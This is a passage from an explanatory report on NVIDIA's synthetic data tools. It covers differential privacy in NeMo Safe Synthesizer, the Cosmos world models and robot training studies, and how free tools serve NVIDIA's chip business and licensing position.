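Suppose that without Maria's record, a generator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a patient with her rare disease and her home town. Leaving δ aside, with ε = 1 her record can multiply that chance by at most e¹, or about 2.7. With ε = 8 the limit is e⁸, or about 2,981, so the chance could rise to almost 30 percent. These are worst cases, and real generators usually reveal much less, but a guarantee with ε = 8 rules out very little by itself.

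Developers usually enforce the limit with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to adjust the model's parameters. DP-SGD changes this in two ways:

adjustment = (1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/|gᵢ|) + noise)

Here gᵢ is the gradient from example i, |gᵢ| is its length, B is the number of examples in the batch and C is a fixed maximum. If C is 1, the method shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. This clipping prevents an unusual patient from having an outsized effect. The method then adds random noise in proportion to C, which makes it hard to tell whether any one patient was in the training data. Every training step uses up some of the privacy limit, so longer training needs more noise for the same ε. Once training ends, the hospital can generate as many records as it likes without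 weakening the privacy guarantee.

### What NVIDIA offers now

Gretel's open-source generator, gretel-synthetics, included "differentially private learning", according to Gretel, as did the fine-tuned models it sold later.

NVIDIA's current tool, NeMo Safe Synthesizer, closely resembles Gretel's original three-part product. According to NVIDIA's *Private by Design*, the tool first replaces names, addresses and similar details with invented ones, then fine-tunes a small language model on the table's rows, generates new rows, and scores them for quality and privacy. An informal wiki page, *NeMo Safe Synthesizer*, still described the tool as an early-access service in April 2026. Developers can also install it as a package.

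By default, Safe Synthesizer replaces personal details but does not use differential privacy. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy* justifies this by claiming that generating synthetic data already gives a high level of privacy, which is often sufficient. NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data Generation for Agentic AI* also says the company designed the default settings to meet privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and GDPR in Europe.

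Developers who do turn on differential privacy get fairly loose advice. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy Tutorial* describes privacy as very strong at ε = 1, moderate from 6 to 10 and weak above 10, yet it recommends starting between 8 and 12. At ε = 12, one record can change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 163,000. The standard setting also protects individual records rather than people. A patient with three visits has three records, so that patient's effective ε is roughly three times as large unless the developer groups the visits.

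### Do synthetic records leak without it?

Research goes against the claim that synthesis is usually private enough. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular person was in the source data. Their attacker trained generators on data with and without that person, learned how the outputs differed, and looked for those differences in the published records. Many people were fairly safe, but those with unusual records often were not, and it was hard to predict who would be exposed. Replacing names does not solve this, because an unusual combination of age, illness and treatment can still identify someone.

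Companies have often checked privacy by measuring how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao et al., 2025) found that datasets could pass this check and still be highly vulnerable to attack. A patient's record can influence the patterns in a synthetic table even if no row resembles it. So NVIDIA's assurance that synthetic rows have no one-to-one match with real ones is weak evidence of privacy.

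This criticism applies only partly to Safe Synthesizer, because its privacy score comes from simulated attacks as well as a search for copies. That is a better test, but a single score out of 10 could hide a few badly exposed patients, and a stronger attack might succeed where the simulated ones fail. The two studies tested other, mostly older kinds of generator, so they don't show how much NVIDIA's tool leaks.

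The argument for leaving differential privacy off is that turning it on makes the data less accurate. Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) and tested it on recognising handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 98.3 percent without privacy to 97 percent at ε = 8, 95 percent at ε = 2 and 90 percent at ε = 0.5. Recognising digits is an easy task, and there were 60,000 training images, so the loss on a small medical table could be much larger.

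NVIDIA's *Data Synthesis* recommends at least 10,000 training records and warns that quality may drop significantly with fewer. The hospital in Cretu's example has 1,000 cancer patients, a tenth of that minimum. Synthetic data would probably represent its rarest patients worst, since noise that hides one person also hides a pattern that only a few people share. The hospital may have to choose between useful synthetic records and ones it can safely share.

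## How do Cosmos and the free developer tools serve NVIDIA's business?

Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of world models and data tools, makes training data for robots and vehicles. NVIDIA gives most of it away, as it does with Nemotron and Data Designer, and earns its money mainly from the computers that run such software. This makes good business sense even if few developers pay for the tools. It is less certain how much the generated data improves real robots, because NVIDIA ran the main experiments itself and some were small.

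### Why robots need generated data

Language models can learn from trillions of words already on the web, but robots need recordings that match what their cameras saw with the commands their motors received, and no archive of that size exists. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a paper on a model for humanoid robots, calls the existing recordings "data islands" because robots differ in their joints, sensors and controls. Recording more usually requires a person to steer a robot by remote control, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of work.

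NVIDIA's earlier tool, Omniverse Replicator, makes pictures of simulated scenes. A developer might put a forklift and some pallets in a virtual warehouse, then have the program randomly vary their positions, the lighting and the camera angle. Each picture comes with exact labels, such as the forklift's outline and its distance from the camera. But somebody has to build the 3D objects, and the pictures don't look quite like camera footage, so a model trained on them may do worse in a real warehouse. Engineers call this problem the sim-to-real gap.

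NVIDIA launched Cosmos in January 2025 to narrow this gap by generating realistic video. It trained the Cosmos models on 18 quadrillion tokens, including 2 million hours of driving, robot and drone footage and synthetic data. On 18 March 2025, the day before Wired's story about Gretel, NVIDIA (2025) announced a larger release with three kinds of model. Cosmos Transfer turns simulated scenes into realistic video. Cosmos Predict generates video from text, images or other video. Cosmos Reason interprets video, for example by predicting that a box will fall off a shelf.

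That release does not mention Gretel, and there is no public sign that Cosmos uses Gretel's technology. Cosmos launched before the acquisition and generates video, while Gretel's products generated tables and text. They seem to share only the purpose of giving developers data they can't easily collect.

### Turning one simulation into many videos

In the warehouse example, Omniverse simulates the forklift driving past the shelves and produces maps that show which pixels belong to which object and how far away each object is. The developer gives these maps to Cosmos Transfer with a description, such as a dusty warehouse at dusk, and Cosmos Transfer generates a video that follows the maps. The forklift's position matches the simulation throughout the video, so the original labels still apply. The developer can therefore make ten labelled videos from one simulation by writing ten descriptions.

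Developers can also control how strictly the video follows each map in different parts of the picture, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025). For example, they could keep the forklift's outline the same and let the background change. Foretellix, which tests self-driving software, can use the model to vary the weather and lighting in driving scenes.

The labels are correct only if the video follows the maps. If Cosmos Transfer turned a distant pedestrian into a lamp post, the label would still be "pedestrian", and a car's vision system would learn the mistake. NVIDIA acknowledges that world models can hallucinate and recommends combining Cosmos with Omniverse to reduce the problem. This should work better for the position of objects, which the maps specify, than for details the maps leave out.

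### Generating robot videos and inferring the actions

Some tasks, such as folding towels or wiping up liquids, are hard to simulate at all. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, an NVIDIA-led study, generated videos of robots doing them instead. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a video model on recordings of the robot, so that it learns how the robot moves.
2. Give the model a photo of a scene and an instruction, such as "water the flowers", and have it generate a video of the robot doing the task.
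3. Use a second model to infer the motor commands. The researchers trained this model on real recordings, where they knew the commands, to look at two frames and predict the movements between them.
4. Train the robot's control model on the videos and the inferred commands.

The researchers tested the method on three real robots, a humanoid called GR1 and two kinds of robot arm.

| Test | Success without generated videos | Success with generated videos |
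|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 45.5% |
| GR1, 14 new behaviours in a familiar place | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| GR1, 13 tasks in new places | 0% | 28.5% |

The first three rows give the fairest comparison because both versions of each robot's control model learned from the same real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 per task. The generated videos therefore probably explain the gain.

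The tests of new behaviours and new places are harder to interpret. The version of GR1 without generated videos had trained only on picking things up and putting them down, while the other version trained on 50 generated videos for each new behaviour. The results show that the videos are much better than no practice, but not how they compare with 50 real demonstrations. Success ranged from 95 percent for watering flowers to 10 percent for closing a lunchbox, and some scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up a bottle without pouring from it.

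Most of these experiments used WAN2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, so they are evidence for the method more than for Cosmos. According to The Robot Report, NVIDIA then built GR00T-Dreams, a version for developers that uses Cosmos Predict2 and Cosmos Reason. GR00T-Dreams can generate the training data from a single image and an instruction, according to NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models*.

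Generated videos can also break the laws of physics, a limitation that *GR00T N1* acknowledges. A cup might pass through the robot's fingers, and the second model would still infer commands for the movement. When NVIDIA generated videos for GR00T N1, it had a language model look at eight frames from each video and remove the videos that did not follow the instruction. Eight frames can easily miss a brief error, and a video can follow the instruction in a physically impossible way.

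### The 40 percent claim

In March 2025, NVIDIA announced that it had generated 780,000 synthetic robot movements in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations. The company said that combining them with real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40 percent compared with real data alone.

The first part of the claim matches the paper and works out to 30 seconds per movement. (Another NVIDIA post gives the number of movements as "over 750K".) But the movements came from a physics simulator, not from Cosmos. People demonstrated tasks by remote control. A program called DexMimicGen then cut each demonstration into short pieces, adjusted them to new object positions, and replayed them in the simulator. It kept only the successful attempts.

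The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. For pre-training, NVIDIA turned a few dozen demonstrations into 540,000, all of which involve moving an object from one container to another. There are 10,000 for each of 54 pairs of containers, such as a plate and a basket.

The 40 percent gain is much harder to check. NVIDIA's announcement gives no task or measure for it, and the figure does not appear in the main text of *GR00T N1*. It is also unclear whether NVIDIA meant percent or percentage points. If a robot succeeded half the time with real data alone, a 40 percent gain would bring it to 70 percent, and a gain of 40 points to 90 percent. In a summary of its robotics research, NVIDIA reports that mixing simulated and real demonstrations gave an average success rate 38 percent higher than using real ones alone. This could be the source of the claim, but that is a guess.

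The paper does test generated video. Adding it to the real demonstrations raised GR1's average success rate by 5.8 points over eight tasks. However, NVIDIA ran at most ten trials per task, so the gain amounts to four or five extra successes and could easily be chance. A test in simulated kitchens is more reliable because it had 24 tasks and 100 trials of each. The gains there were between 4.2 and 8.8 points, depending on the number of demonstrations, but they may not carry over to real kitchens.

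The experiments suggest that generated data helps robots when real demonstrations are scarce. Tests by outside laboratories would be more convincing, because NVIDIA chose the tasks and the comparisons.

### Cosmos in 2026

In 2026 NVIDIA began combining these tools into complete workflows. NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data is having a moment at GTC 2026* describes the Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, an open design for selecting real footage, generating variations of it and checking the results. NVIDIA added Cosmos Evaluator, which scores generated videos, for the checking step. It then released Cosmos 3, a new generation of the models, by the end of July.

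In November, NVIDIA (2026) showed how a coding agent can run the whole process from two prompts. The developer first asks the agent to download and set up the software, then describes the data they want. In one demonstration, the agent turns a single photo of a warehouse into labelled videos of people falling. Synthetic data is sensible here because falls are rarely caught on camera and a company can't wait for enough of them.

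According to an AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post, the tools speed up dataset assembly by up to 60 times, and driving scenarios cost 45 times less than with traditional methods. These figures measure the speed and cost of producing data, not whether a camera system trained on the videos would detect more real falls.

### What NVIDIA gives away and what it sells

Developers can download Data Designer, the Nemotron models, and Cosmos Predict and Transfer for free. NVIDIA has also released more than 10 trillion tokens of pre-training data, according to its *Data for Agents* (2026). NVIDIA charges for chips, for computing time on its DGX Cloud service, and for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a software subscription that includes support. Developers can try NVIDIA-hosted models for free, but large-scale commercial use normally requires payment.

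Free tools can still increase NVIDIA's sales because every synthetic record takes computing power to generate. Even a small Data Designer project can take thousands of model calls, and video takes far more computing. For its robot model GR00T N1, NVIDIA generated 827 hours of robot video, which took about 105,000 hours of computing on its L40 chips, or 127 hours for each hour of video. Pre-training the model took only about 50,000 hours, although on the faster H100 chip.

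NVIDIA's accounts show that computing matters far more to it than software. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its Data Center business, which includes chips, complete systems and networking, brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 percent. The only other line, Edge Computing, brought in about $8.2 billion and covers products such as PCs, cars and robots. NVIDIA does not separate out what the data tools earn in either line.

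Bryan Catanzaro, NVIDIA's vice president of applied deep learning research, gave two reasons for building Nemotron in his January 2026 interview with Interconnects. The first is that NVIDIA must know how developers will build AI models before it can design chips for them. Choices such as how precisely a model stores its numbers can change which chip design is best. NVIDIA trains large models itself because customers such as Meta can tell it only some of what they know. They spent a lot of money to learn it and want to keep it secret.

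The second reason is that NVIDIA can sell more when more people build with AI. Catanzaro described the company's openness as "actually a business decision" rather than charity. He added that NVIDIA depends on selling systems, while other companies may depend on selling a model. NVIDIA can therefore publish datasets and methods that a company dependent on selling its model would want to protect.

By a rough calculation, the tools would probably have to increase NVIDIA's sales only slightly to pay for themselves. Catanzaro said about 500 people worked on Nemotron more or less full time. If each costs NVIDIA $1 million a year, the total is $500 million. NVIDIA keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, so it would need about $670 million in additional sales to cover that, which is less than 0.15 percent of its annual sales at the current rate. The computing power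 for training the models would add to the cost, perhaps by a lot, but the necessary increase in sales would probably still be small.

The tools may also help NVIDIA win large customers such as governments. In its August results, NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership with Japan's government and industry on national AI infrastructure, and added that leading Japanese companies are building models with Nemotron. The Japanese personas and financial datasets make Nemotron more useful to those companies. NVIDIA has a clear commercial interest in the datasets, though it has not shown that they led to any chip sales.

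### Do the tools tie developers to NVIDIA?

The text tools create little lock-in. Data Designer uses NVIDIA-hosted models by default, and many developers will probably never change that. But it also accepts models from other providers, such as Google's Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips. NVIDIA might earn nothing from a project that uses Gemini. The finished dataset is an ordinary file that the developer can use to train a model on any hardware.

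The tools for robots and vehicles tie developers more closely to NVIDIA. Omniverse needs NVIDIA's RTX graphics chips to draw its scenes, and NVIDIA develops and tests Cosmos on its own hardware. A company that has built its warehouse in Omniverse would have to redo much of that work to switch. But the models are open, and *DreamGen* used Alibaba's video model successfully, so developers can replace the models more easily than their Omniverse scenes.

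Licences can also restrict developers. What they may do with synthetic data depends on the licence of the model that generated it, not on Data Designer's. NVIDIA's open model licence, introduced with Nemotron-4 340B, allows commercial use, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of the models' output. A company can therefore train its own model on Nemotron's output, even one that competes with Nemotron.

Other model developers have been stricter. OpenAI's terms have long forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Meta has allowed training on Llama's output since Llama 3.1 in 2024, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must start the model's name with "Llama". These terms still apply when someone uses the models through Data Designer. Nemotron is therefore one of the safer choices for a company that wants to sell its own model,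 which helps NVIDIA without technical lock-in.

Amazon's approach ties customers more closely to its own service. Amazon Bedrock, which rents out access to models, has offered Model Distillation since December 2024. A large model answers the customer's prompts, and Bedrock trains a smaller model on the answers. This is easier than building a pipeline in Data Designer, but the customer then pays Amazon to run the smaller model on its servers. NVIDIA can let developers take their data elsewhere because many of the other companies they might use, including Amazon, also buy its chips.

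Catanzaro denied that NVIDIA aims to prevent competition. His interviewer, Nathan Lambert, pointed out that NVIDIA still gains a large advantage over chip rivals such as AMD if most AI research happens on its hardware. These claims can both be true, because NVIDIA doesn't need to block other chips if researchers write and test their software on NVIDIA chips first.

Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models and datasets, will be a bigger test of NVIDIA's openness. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced in September that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, more than 30 times the likely price of Gretel. More than 18 million people use the site, including many who build models for other companies' chips. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder and then its chief executive, promised that the site would keep supporting other chips and clouds, and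 that developers would not need NVIDIA hardware to use it. By mid-November, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, was interim chief executive, so someone other than Huang may be responsible for keeping that promise.
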